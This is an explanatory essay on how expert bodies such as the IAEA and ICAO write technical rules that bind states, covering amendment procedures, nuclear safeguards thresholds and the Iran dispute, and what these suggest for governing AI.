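# Expert bodies that write binding technical rules for international regimes, and what they suggest for AI

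## How technical rules written by experts come to bind states

An international rule-writing body is a committee, panel or agency that drafts technical requirements for states to follow. These rules cover the distance between aircraft in flight, the capital a bank must hold against its loans, the pesticide residue allowed on fruit, and the amount of missing plutonium that nuclear inspectors must be able to detect. The drafters are mostly engineers, scientists and regulators. Few legislatures debate the rules line by line, yet most countries apply them. A state that ignores them can lose flights, trade or credit.

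People who want international rules for artificial intelligence have lately taken an interest in these bodies. In spring 2023, three cofounders of the AI company OpenAI called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee work on superintelligence, and others soon suggested copying the aviation and climate bodies, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Whether it makes sense to copy the existing bodies depends on how they get states to follow rules written by specialists, and their methods are quite different.

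### Why states let specialists write the rules

States delegate when they give a body the power to draft, recommend or decide rules on their behalf. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) counts any case in which two or more states authorize an international body to decide or act, even if the body can only give advice. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues) counts only conditional grants of authority that the states can take back. The wider definition suits technical rules better, since some of the most influential bodies have no formal power to bind anyone.

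The most obvious reason to delegate is expertise. A body that does the same task year after year learns things that no single ministry would. Bradley and Kelley also note that delegation reduces the need for negotiation. A treaty cannot settle every detail in advance, and a standing body can fill the gaps without all the governments having to negotiate again. Delegation can also make states' promises more believable, because a state has less reason to cheat when somebody else is checking.

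In return, the state gives up some control. It must accept compromises among governments that wanted different things, and staff who have their own preferences. Supervision is also weaker in practice than on paper, because the specialists know more than the officials who oversee them. Bradley and Kelley think these drawbacks are fairly small for matters like air-traffic rules and postal cooperation, which is partly why delegation is so worthwhile there. The analogy to AI calls for caution, because a limit on who may train the most powerful models would affect industrial and military strength, and states may find it much harder to delegate that decision.

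States also delegate rule-writing less often than one might expect. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settling of disputes. When states do set up a way to change the rules, they usually keep the vote among themselves, which political scientists call pooling. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, report that earlier researchers found little true delegation in the way states amend treaties. "Binding rules written by experts" therefore usually means that experts write the text and states make it binding by voting, signing or not objecting.

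### From draft to enforcement

A technical rule typically passes through drafting, adoption, acceptance and enforcement, and different people can be in charge of each stage. At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), an expert group drafts a standard, a technical commission reviews it and sends it to governments and industry for comment, and a council of 36 states votes on it, as Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* describes. The process usually takes about two years. ICAO maintains more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures.

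The stage that outsiders most easily overlook is member acceptance, in which a state adopts the rule in its national law and applies it. A state's delegate can vote for a rule in Montreal without its transport ministry ever changing a regulation at home.

Enforcement mostly falls to governments as well. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, cannot enforce its own treaties, according to its guide *Conventions*. The state whose flag a ship flies is responsible for inspecting it and punishing violations. A port state usually accepts the ship's safety certificate, but the main safety treaty requires port officers to keep the ship in harbour if they have clear grounds to think that it does not match the certificate and is unfit to sail.

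### The ways a technical rule can bind

The most direct way to bind states to a technical rule is to put it in the text of a treaty, but treaties are hard to change. Under the default rules of international law, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment generally needs unanimous consent and binds only the states that accept it. Negotiators therefore tend to move technical detail into annexes that are easier to amend. *Article 10* of the ozone treaties, which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) administers, makes each annex an integral part of the treaty but limits annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement that phases out ozone-destroying chemicals, takes this approach. Its annexes list the controlled substances, and its expert panels advise the governments that vote on them.

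Bélanger and Morin looked for such procedures in 691 environmental treaties. They found 491 procedures in 335 treaties, and 163 of the procedures applied only to annexes. Treaties with a procedure averaged 1.42 amendments, compared with 0.10 for treaties without one. Some of that gap probably arises because negotiators who expect a subject to change are more likely to include a procedure.

Tacit acceptance is a procedure by which a rule binds members unless enough of them object by a deadline. Shipping shows why states invented it. The 1960 treaty on safety at sea required two thirds of its members to accept each amendment, so members that did nothing held amendments up. Governments adopted amendments six times between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. The replacement treaty of 1974 counts silence as acceptance for amendments to most of its technical annexes.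 These amendments take effect after a set period, normally two years, unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

An opt-out lets one member lawfully stay outside a rule while remaining in the regime. It frees only the state that uses it, whereas enough objections under tacit acceptance stop the rule for everybody. Some treaties have both. Under the European wildlife convention, an amendment takes effect after three months unless a third of the parties object, and it then binds only the parties that did not object, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Appendix I*, an entry in a treaty database. ICAO's standards are broadly similar, because a state that cannot or will not comply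 may notify the organization that its practice differs.

States agree more readily to fast procedures when they can refuse new rules, but members can then end up bound by different rules. Bélanger and Morin give the example of the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, whose members have added 20 substances to the original 12. Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven.

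A rule can also become binding because another treaty refers to it. Specialists write food standards for the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency set up in the 1960s. The standards are voluntary on their own, but a World Trade Organization agreement in effect makes them part of trade law. As Bradley and Kelley explain, a state that wants stricter rules than Codex must produce scientific evidence that the extra protection is necessary, and the European Union lost a dispute over hormones in beef on this point.

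The IAEA binds states largely by contract. Its inspections of civilian nuclear programmes, called safeguards, rest on an agreement with each state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges states without nuclear weapons to conclude one. Julia Morse, in a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), argues that these states accepted intrusive monitoring because it gave them access to technology they could not otherwise get. (Microsoft sells AI systems and has a stake in how governments regulate them, which matters more for the volume's advice on AI than for its history.) Because safeguards rest on contracts, improvements to the agency's model agreement apply only to states that sign the new version.

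Finally, states may follow a rule that has no legal force because ignoring it could hurt their economies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for the capital that banks must hold. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force, but members commit to writing the standards into national law on a fixed timetable. Countries outside the Committee widely adopt them too, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*. Morse argues that governments do so because they want foreign capital and therefore care about their reputation with investors. This pressure is easier to see with the Financial Action Task Force, an informal body that works against money laundering. Since 2010 it has published lists of countries that fall short of its standards. Banks elsewhere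 then charge clients from those countries more and process their payments more slowly, which Morse judges to be extremely effective pressure.

A decision can therefore have legal force without practical force, or practical force without legal force. Bradley and Kelley use separate scales for whether a decision obliges a state and whether anyone can make the state comply. The International Court of Justice issues binding judgments but has no direct means of enforcing them. The Basel Committee is largely the reverse, because its standards are not legally binding but states face practical pressure to adopt them.

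### Assessment, decision and capture

In many regimes, experts assess the evidence and government representatives choose the rule. Bradley and Kelley draw a similar line between authority to research and advise, which never binds, and regulatory authority, which fills in the details of existing obligations. This separation lets scientists report unwelcome findings without seeming to dictate policy, and it keeps ministers answerable for the burdens the policy imposes. It can also cause delay. Morse notes that a broad effort to reach scientific consensus lets governments put off action by saying they are waiting for the result.

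Scientific questions and questions about acceptable risk tend to be hard to separate when experts set technical parameters. A technical parameter is a number or test inside a rule, such as a quantity, limit or threshold, that settles what the rule requires in practice. Toxicologists can estimate how many people a given residue would harm, but they cannot derive from that estimate how many harmed people are acceptable. The limit their committee sets depends on answers to both questions.

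The people who know most about a technology often work for the companies that sell it, so nearly every rule-writing body relies on them. ICAO, for example, consults heavily with private experts, though governments give the final approval. This reliance becomes capture only when rules are steered toward the interests of those they regulate and away from the regime's purpose. For example, a committee can use an engine maker's data on how quickly a part wears out to set the inspection interval without being captured. But it has been captured if it sets a longer interval than the data support because inspections are expensive for the maker, which puts passengers at risk.

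An outsider often cannot tell which of these happened, because the same engineer may bring both the data and the preference. It helps to know whether anyone without a stake could check the figures, and whether the final text departs from the evidence in a way that suits the industry. Hawkins and colleagues point out that outside interests can lobby governments, which then instruct the body, or lobby the body directly. A safeguard against one route may do nothing about the other. They also describe slippage, in which a body's staff shift policy toward their own preferences. This can happen without any company's involvement and calls for different remedies.

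### Rules that a machine carries out

The enforcement methods described so far all let a person decide whether to apply the rule. A port officer can let a ship that breaks the rules sail, and a supervisor can give a bank another year to comply. A self-enforcing rule is applied by a technical system, without an official deciding each case. For example, an AI chip could count the calculations in a training run, the computing job that produces an AI model, and shut down if the count passed a legal limit and the operator had no licence. Airliners already have something close to this in their collision-avoidance software, which calculates an escape manoeuvre and instructs the pilots to fly it.

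Some people concerned about dangerous AI want AI systems to monitor other AI systems and block forbidden actions. Such a monitoring system needs an exact definition of what is forbidden, and "dangerous" is too vague. Somebody has to choose the threshold, the test for violations and the exceptions, and revise them as the technology changes. If no international body does this, the company that builds the monitoring system will, or the government that controls the company. Other states would then have good reason to distrust the system, however well it worked.

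### Four questions for each body

Four questions help identify who has power over a body's rules, since its label reveals little about this. Who drafts the text? Who decides that it becomes a rule? Who influences the drafters and deciders, and how? Who can refuse the rule, either by blocking it for everyone or by staying outside it?

The answers can differ within one regime. Governments nominate ICAO's technical commissioners, for instance, but according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, the commissioners act as independent experts and do not represent any state. The council that votes on their proposals consists of states.

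The question about refusal may be the hardest for AI. Bélanger and Morin found that treaties with very unequal members are less likely to include an amendment procedure, and that any procedure they do include tends to protect each state's consent more strongly. They interpret this as a sign that powerful states do not want to give up their bargaining strength for a procedure that could change the rules without their agreement. A few countries develop most of the advanced AI systems and chips, as the Carnegie Endowment's paper observes, so a treaty on AI would probably start from this kind of inequality.

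## Nuclear safeguards at the International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA dates from 1957. Its inspectors check that governments are not secretly using the material in civilian nuclear plants for bombs. A Board of Governors with 35 member states makes the main decisions. A Director General leads the permanent staff, called the secretariat.

Different people write the rules for these inspections at each level. Member states negotiated a model agreement. Each government signs its own version of it, and officials then agree on procedures for each plant. The secretariat and its expert advisers set most of the quantities and deadlines that determine how often inspectors come.

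### From the treaty to the plant

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leaves the terms of safeguards to the agreement that each state signs with the IAEA. A committee of member states negotiated a model for these agreements in 1970 and 1971. The Board adopted resolutions on the work in July 1970 and February 1971, according to the IAEA's *International Atomic Energy Agency Guidelines for Safeguards Agreements under Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1971), and approved the full text that April. It asked the Director General to use the model as the basis for negotiating with each government. The model's formal title is *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), but specialists call it INFCIRC/153, after its document number.

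A state usually signs a comprehensive agreement, which covers all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, this includes material the state has failed to declare, a point that became important after 1991.

Some states have lighter obligations. The NPT does not require China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States to accept safeguards, because it recognizes them as nuclear-weapon states. Each has volunteered some civilian facilities for inspection, partly to address concerns that safeguards would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. States with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of the procedures. Under the original 1974 text, they did not have to let inspectors in. The Board recognized this as a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text, but the old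 version still applies to states that have not replaced it.

Under the safeguards agreement, the state and the IAEA draw up subsidiary arrangements that set out how the procedures will work. A general part covers matters such as reporting deadlines, and an attachment for each facility describes what inspectors will do there. These documents are normally confidential, so outsiders can read a country's safeguards agreement but can't find out what inspectors do at a particular plant.

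### How eight kilograms becomes an inspection schedule

INFCIRC/153 gives inspectors the task of detecting, in good time, the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons, but it does not define how much is significant. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995) reports that the figures came from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), an expert panel that advises the agency, and traces the underlying numbers to a 1967 United Nations document.

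A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20 percent of the uranium is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. Cochran and Paine criticized these values in 1995, and the 2022 glossary still gives them.

Deadlines for detecting a diversion depend on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates these times on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built the necessary plants and tested the other components. The 2001 edition of its glossary combines the conversion times with detection goals. The goals below apply to states where the agency has not been able to rule out hidden nuclear activities.

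| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg plutonium, or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure, unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

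The goals follow the conversion times only loosely. A government that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could make it into finished weapon parts before the next monthly visit, although it would still have to assemble the weapon.

An invented example shows how these numbers determine the work. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium oxide. One significant quantity is four cans. Since the material is unirradiated, inspectors need to come about once a month, but they do not have to examine every can. If someone has emptied four cans and the inspectors pick *n* cans at random, the chance that they miss all four is:

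(100 − *n*)(99 − *n*)(98 − *n*)(97 − *n*) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97)

The agency's "high" standard is a 90 percent chance of detection, which requires checking 44 cans. Its "low" standard is a 20 percent chance, which requires checking only six.

If the significant quantity were 4 kg, the inspectors would be looking for two empty cans and would have to check 69. At 1 kg, a single empty can would exceed the limit, and they would have to check 90. If the plutonium were in spent fuel instead, they could inspect every three months. Real sampling plans are more complicated, because instruments make errors and a thief could take a little from many cans. But changing the definition of a significant quantity can double the inspectors' workload without any government signing a new agreement.

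### The argument that the quantities are too high

In August 1994, Cochran and Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, asked the IAEA to cut its significant quantities for weapon-usable material about eightfold, to 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and American designers had known since the early 1950s how to build bombs with much less. American regulators already applied their strictest controls to 2 kg. Cochran and Paine also rejected the allowance for manufacturing losses, because a state could recover much of the lost material. They argued that the threshold should be well below the minimum needed for one bomb, because a state could divert small amounts from several plants.

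Cochran and Paine's main example is a fuel plant that processes about 700 kg of plutonium a year. Around 15 kg gets stuck in the equipment each year, and the operator can measure this residue only to within about 10 percent, so the uncertainty is 1.5 kg after one year and 7.5 kg after five. The IAEA would become seriously concerned only after about five years if its threshold were 8 kg, but would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out within the first year if it were 1 kg. Cochran and Paine conclude that the higher threshold could let a state hide several bombs' worth of plutonium in the measurement error.

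The IAEA mostly did not dispute the physics. Its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. Kyd said that member states set the benchmarks and preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, with 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities in 60 countries, and Kyd thought lower thresholds could easily double that spending.

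Bruno Pellaud, the head of the agency's safeguards department, wrote its formal reply. He said that repeated reviews had considered the mass and type of material, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had not found enough reason to change the values. He also argued that the threshold mattered less than the critics thought, because inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, including 7 kg of plutonium when the threshold is 8 kg.

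That argument is reasonable for the store of cans, where a smaller theft is harder to catch. It is less convincing for the fuel plant, where the threshold also determines when inspectors start to worry. If cost is one reason for the figure, the figure is partly a policy choice, though its definition reads like a statement about bombs. Governments may reasonably decide that they cannot afford more inspections. That decision would be easier to debate if the agency published its estimate of the material needed for a bomb separately from the level of risk its members accept.

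Industry had an interest in the outcome. An executive at the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, a company that extracted plutonium from spent fuel, told the *New York Times* that the proposal would force plants to install expensive new instruments. The executive accused the critics of wanting to shut the business down, and they did oppose the commercial use of plutonium. Some weapons experts suspected that governments had kept the controls loose to help the nuclear industry grow. This charge of capture is plausible, but the articles and letters that Cochran and Paine reprint do not prove it.

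Experts outside the agency were also divided. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime government adviser, thought the plutonium figure should be lowered to 4 kg or less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, opposed announcing a lower standard because it was not clear that terrorists could build a bomb with so little plutonium.

### New rules after Iraq

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme despite its comprehensive safeguards agreement. Until then, they had concentrated on the material that Iraq declared, and much of the secret work took place elsewhere. Inspectors needed to know whether a government's declaration was complete, and they could not have learned this by counting material more accurately at the declared sites.

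One remedy was a change to Code 3.1, the part of the subsidiary arrangements that governs when a state must tell the IAEA about a new plant. Under the old version, the state normally had to provide design information 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so a government could build almost an entire enrichment plant before telling the agency. The modified code, which the Board approved in 1992 on the Director General's proposal, requires the information as soon as the government decides to build. The agency put it into effect by exchanging letters with each state, without renegotiating the main agreements.

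Other changes needed more authority. In 1993 the agency began a review called Programme 93+2, which sorted possible measures by whether existing agreements allowed them. Inspectors could, for example, take environmental samples at places they already had the right to visit. But the agency could not demand broader information or visit many additional locations without new consent from states. The Board approved a model Additional Protocol for those measures in May 1997. A state that accepts it must report on activities such as uranium mining and give inspectors access to more places.

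States can decline the Additional Protocol because it is legally separate from the safeguards agreement that the NPT requires. If a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement signs the protocol, it must accept all of the protocol's measures. According to the IAEA, protocols were in force in 136 states by about 2021, more than two thirds of the states with safeguards agreements.

In return for accepting a protocol, a state can receive fewer inspections at some of its plants. The secretariat must first conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, which it can do once the protocol is in force and inspectors find no sign of hidden activities. The agency first reached this broader conclusion for a state in 1999. A government that declines the protocol may keep more of its nuclear activities private, but it cannot get this endorsement.

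### The dispute over the state-level concept

The secretariat also changed how it used its existing powers. Between 1988 and 1995 it had developed the Safeguards Criteria, which listed the checks for each type of facility. Under these criteria, the secretariat assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb, so it applied similar checks in every country to plants of the same type with similar material.

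Under the state-level concept, the secretariat looks at a country's nuclear activities as a whole and writes an inspection plan specific to that country. Analysts identify the technically plausible routes by which the country could acquire enough material for a bomb, and direct inspections at those routes. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat this as a separate stage in the history of safeguards. The secretariat first used the term in its report for 2004, and in 2011 it began to prepare these plans for more states.

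Between 2012 and 2014 several member states, notably Russia, objected that the secretariat had changed the rules without their involvement. The inspection plans are internal documents, and the critics did not want officials in Vienna to decide in private how much suspicion each country deserved. They also worried that intelligence from rival governments would influence the plans.

In reports to the Board in 2013 and 2014, the secretariat answered that the concept created no new rights or obligations and did not reinterpret existing ones. It also limited itself to six factors that can make one country's plan differ from another's, including the country's nuclear industry, the type of agreement it has signed and how well it cooperates with inspectors. According to the 2022 glossary, officials must assess these factors objectively, and analysing routes to a bomb does not involve judging a government's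 intentions.

The secretariat seems to have had the better argument on the narrow legal question. Comprehensive agreements already covered all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and INFCIRC/153 lets the agency adjust the frequency and intensity of inspections. But a large part of the complaint was that a government can receive more inspections without any change in its legal obligations. The closed list of factors makes favouritism harder, but someone still has to judge how well a state cooperates, and its government may disagree.

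### Iran as a test of refusal

Iran shows what happens when a state refuses a technical rule that it has no right to refuse. It stopped applying modified Code 3.1 on 23 February 2021. In the Director General's June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA maintains that the code is a legal obligation. Every other state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities applies it. In a resolution with the same title that month, the Board also insisted that Iran apply the code, and stressed that Iran could not amend or suspend its safeguards agreement alone. In September, the European Union also said that Iran could not suspend the code unilaterally.

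Because of the refusal, the IAEA has not received early designs for new reactors that Iran has announced. Iran continues to develop new facilities, according to a joint Western statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Iran first told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day Israeli strikes began but had to cancel. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

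Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. It had signed the protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. A state is normally free not to ratify or apply the protocol, but the UN Security Council has called on Iran to do both, so the agency regards Iran's refusal as contrary to the Council's resolutions.

Iran's refusal to cooperate became much broader after the war of June 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had cooperated poorly over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections in September, but Iran declared that agreement over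 in November, and the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

By mid-November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors into the sites bombed in June 2025. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters). The agency cannot say where Iran's highly enriched uranium is. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 percent when the strikes began. At 60 percent, that amounts to about 265 kg of uranium-235, which is between ten and eleven significant quantities, or about 88 under the 3 kg threshold that Cochran and Paine proposed. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month but had not done so for 17 months.

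Iran argues that the attacks and the threat of new ones make ordinary inspections impossible. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit. The Director General accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has repeatedly said that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. But the agency maintains that no circumstances allow Iran to suspend the agreement, and the Western powers add that inspectors face no technical obstacle.

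On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After an earlier report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and later imposed sanctions. Russia and China voted against the 2026 report, and either can veto Council action, so the Council is unlikely to respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

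Iran's suspension of Code 3.1 is better evidence of how well the inspection rules work than events since June 2025, because it began more than four years before the strikes. Few governments would readily show inspectors their bombed facilities while another state was threatening to bomb them again. Before the strikes, the agency could document Iran's breach but could not make it resume applying the code. Still, the other states with significant nuclear programmes accepted a stricter rule sent by letter, which is a considerable success for such a modest procedure.

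### What does not carry over to AI

Several proposals for an international AI agency take the IAEA as their model, but the comparison has weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and compare the result with a state's accounts. A trained AI model is a file, and copying it leaves the original in place, so a later count would not reveal the theft. Safeguards also depend on the time it takes to make a bomb from stolen material. Turning even plutonium metal into bomb parts takes a week or more, whereas a thief can run a stolen model as soon as they have suitable computers. An AI inspectorate would probably have to prevent theft, because it could do little about the copies after detecting one.

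Nuclear safeguards and AI also differ in the number of places to inspect. A thousand nuclear facilities were already a heavy workload for 200 inspectors. Training the largest AI models requires big data centres, which are fairly few, but people can run or modify an existing model in many more places.

The IAEA has also been able to keep its main quantities for decades, because the physics of a bomb does not change. Its 8 kg figure for plutonium may be too high, but it is going out of date far more slowly than a comparable limit for AI would. An AI rule might require a licence for any training run above a certain amount of computation. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a limit that was sensible when experts chose it could soon miss dangerous models.

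The states with the most advanced nuclear weapons programmes have the lightest safeguards obligations. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading developers to be of much use. Most of them are based in the United States and China, which accept nuclear inspections only at facilities they volunteer.

People who defend the analogy reply that inspectors could count chips instead of models. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the largest training runs need thousands of them in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. An agency could keep a register of the chips, check it against what the data centres hold and investigate any that were missing. This seems to be a good way to monitor the training of the largest models, but it does not help much with models already in circulation.

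Even at a registered data centre, inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. But a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. The agency would need access to records of the computation, or monitoring equipment that the operator could not tamper with. Companies and governments might resist this more strongly than a count of their chips, because it could expose trade secrets or military work.

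Defenders also point out that safeguards were built up in stages. The first rules, from 1961, covered only small reactors. The Board extended them to larger reactors in 1964 and to plants that reprocess spent fuel in 1966, and the agency began looking seriously for hidden programmes only after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. On this view, an AI agency could begin with a few large data centres and a rough computing threshold, then extend its rules as it learned. The nuclear record partly supports this, since inspections have worked from an imprecise number for half a century. But the agency got its strongest new powers only after the discovery in Iraq, and states could still decline them.

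## Aviation standards at the International Civil Aviation Organization

Governments negotiated the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in 1944, and the treaty established ICAO when it took effect in 1947. Its 96 articles mostly set out general principles. The technical detail is in 19 annexes, on subjects from pilot licences to accident investigation. ICAO's Council, made up of 40 states elected by the 193 member states, can amend the annexes without a new treaty.

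The annexes contain standards and recommended practices. A standard is a specification that ICAO considers necessary for the safety or regularity of international flight, and states must tell ICAO if they depart from it. A recommended practice is one that ICAO considers merely desirable. States should try to follow it, but the convention does not require them to report departures.

### From proposal to application

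A state, a body within ICAO or another international organization can propose a new standard. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, decides whether to take up a proposal. It usually gives complex questions to a panel of 15 to 20 specialists and leaves simpler ones to ICAO's staff. When the panel agrees on a text, the commission gives it a preliminary review, mostly limited to controversial points, and ICAO sends it to governments and international organizations in a "state letter". The commission then settles the final wording after considering the replies.

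IFATCA's *Making SARPs*, a guide by the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, gives time limits for most of the later steps.

| Step | Who acts | Usual timing |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the draft | Governments and international organizations | 3 months |
| Adoption | Council, by a two-thirds vote | After the commission's final review |
| Disapproval | All member states | 3 months from receiving the adopted text |
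| Effective date | Automatic, unless a majority disapproves | 4 months after adoption |
| Notice of differences | Each state that will not comply | At least 1 month before application |
| Application | Governments, airlines, airports and others | About 8 months after adoption, normally in November |

Under Article 90 of the convention, adopting a standard takes two thirds of the Council, which is currently 27 of its 40 members. Those 27 governments make up 14 percent of the organization's membership. A majority of all member states, at least 97, can then block the standard by registering disapproval. Albisinni writes in *The Rise of Global Standards* that this has never happened, and thinks it would be hard to organize so many governments in three months.

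This probably overstates the Council's freedom. A government that dislikes a draft can say so in its reply to the state letter, and the commission may change the text before any vote. A government that still objects can notify a difference and follow its own rule, which is far easier than recruiting 96 allies for a veto. Shipping's tacit acceptance procedure requires only one third of the members for a collective veto. In aviation, the opt-out seems to meet most of the need for a veto.

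ICAO's usual figure of two years ends at adoption. Standards apply eight months later, for a total of about 32 months. IFATCA also gives a figure of two years, but it counts from the preliminary review to application and so leaves out the panel's drafting. The Council can skip consultation if it considers a matter urgent, but ICAO's policy is to amend each annex no more than once a year, because governments have trouble keeping their own regulations up to date.

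### Experts who do not speak for their governments

Governments and international organizations nominate the members of a panel, but the members, like the commissioners, serve in a personal capacity. *Aviation Safety and ICAO* (Huang 2009) explains that ICAO's rules require them to give their professional opinion rather than the established policy of whoever nominated them. Their report is therefore advice to the commission and does not bind any government.

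This arrangement lets an engineer accept a workable compromise without first asking the transport ministry for instructions, and the ministry can still object when the state letter arrives. Panels are also cheaper and quicker than the large technical meetings, open to every member state, where governments used to prepare most amendments. ICAO has relied mainly on panels since the 1980s.

Huang, who worked at ICAO, sees two drawbacks to having expert panels draft the standards. Most member states have nobody on a given panel, and the experts from rich countries have more money and technical support. Developing countries can win votes in the full Assembly, but the more specialized the subject, the less likely they are to influence the draft. The commission and the Council can in theory rewrite a panel's proposal, but Huang writes that it is hard for a policy body to change a package that specialists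 have already assembled.

The experts' independence also has limits. In 2016 the international pilots' federation had a member on 15 panels. Its representative at ICAO wrote in InterPilot (2016), the federation's magazine, that the job included getting the federation's policies into each new standard that came before the commission. This is little cause for alarm, because pilots know a great deal about flying and have obvious reasons to want it to be safe. But a panel's report may still reflect the views of its members' employers.

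Albisinni points out that panels also weigh safety against cost in their recommendations. Keeping aircraft farther apart, for example, is safer but means that airports can handle fewer flights.

### A larger Council after ten years

In October 2016 governments signed two protocols to enlarge the Council from 36 to 40 members and the commission from 19 to 21. Each protocol needed 128 ratifications. Ecuador supplied the last one for both on 12 June 2026, according to ATC News' *International community enhances governance of global aviation* (2026). An extraordinary session of the Assembly filled the new Council seats on 20 November. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026) reports that Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110.

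The change does little to address Huang's worry that a small group of states could control the rules. The Council included 19 percent of member states when Huang wrote and includes 21 percent now. The delay is more instructive, because changing two numbers in the treaty took nearly ten years, while ICAO typically adopts a technical standard in two years.

### Whether the standards bind

Under Article 37, states agree to work together to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds it impracticable to comply or considers different rules necessary, but it must notify ICAO immediately. When a standard is amended, the article gives states 60 days from adoption to give notice, although ICAO accepts notices under its working timetable until a month before the amendment applies. ICAO then informs the other members.

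Lawyers have argued for decades about how far this binds states. Thomas Buergenthal, who wrote an influential study of ICAO's lawmaking, thought states have no real obligation to comply, because a government can always find a practical reason not to. The drafting history gives this view some support. Edward Warner, who presented the relevant committee's report at the Chicago conference, said the annexes had "no compulsory force" and that each state could adopt its own regulations.

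Assad Kotaite, a longtime president of the Council, took the opposite view. He called the system watertight because the convention gives a state only two options, to comply or to file a difference. Huang agrees, and reads Warner's remark as referring only to the freedom to file differences. The wording of Article 90, under which annexes become effective and come into force, would be odd for mere suggestions. Huang also suggests that a few standards have become binding on everyone, such as the duty to keep unauthorized weapons off aircraft. It is hard to imagine other states tolerating a formal notice that a country had decided to allow such weapons on board.

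The duty to notify does not settle the argument. Foreign pilots need to know about unusual local rules whether or not the standards are binding, so the drafters could have wanted notification in either case. The disagreement has the most bearing on a state that neither complies nor files. On Huang's reading it has broken the standard as well as the duty to notify, while on Buergenthal's it has probably only failed to send a letter. (Over the high seas the question hardly arises, because Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air there directly and no state can substitute its own.)

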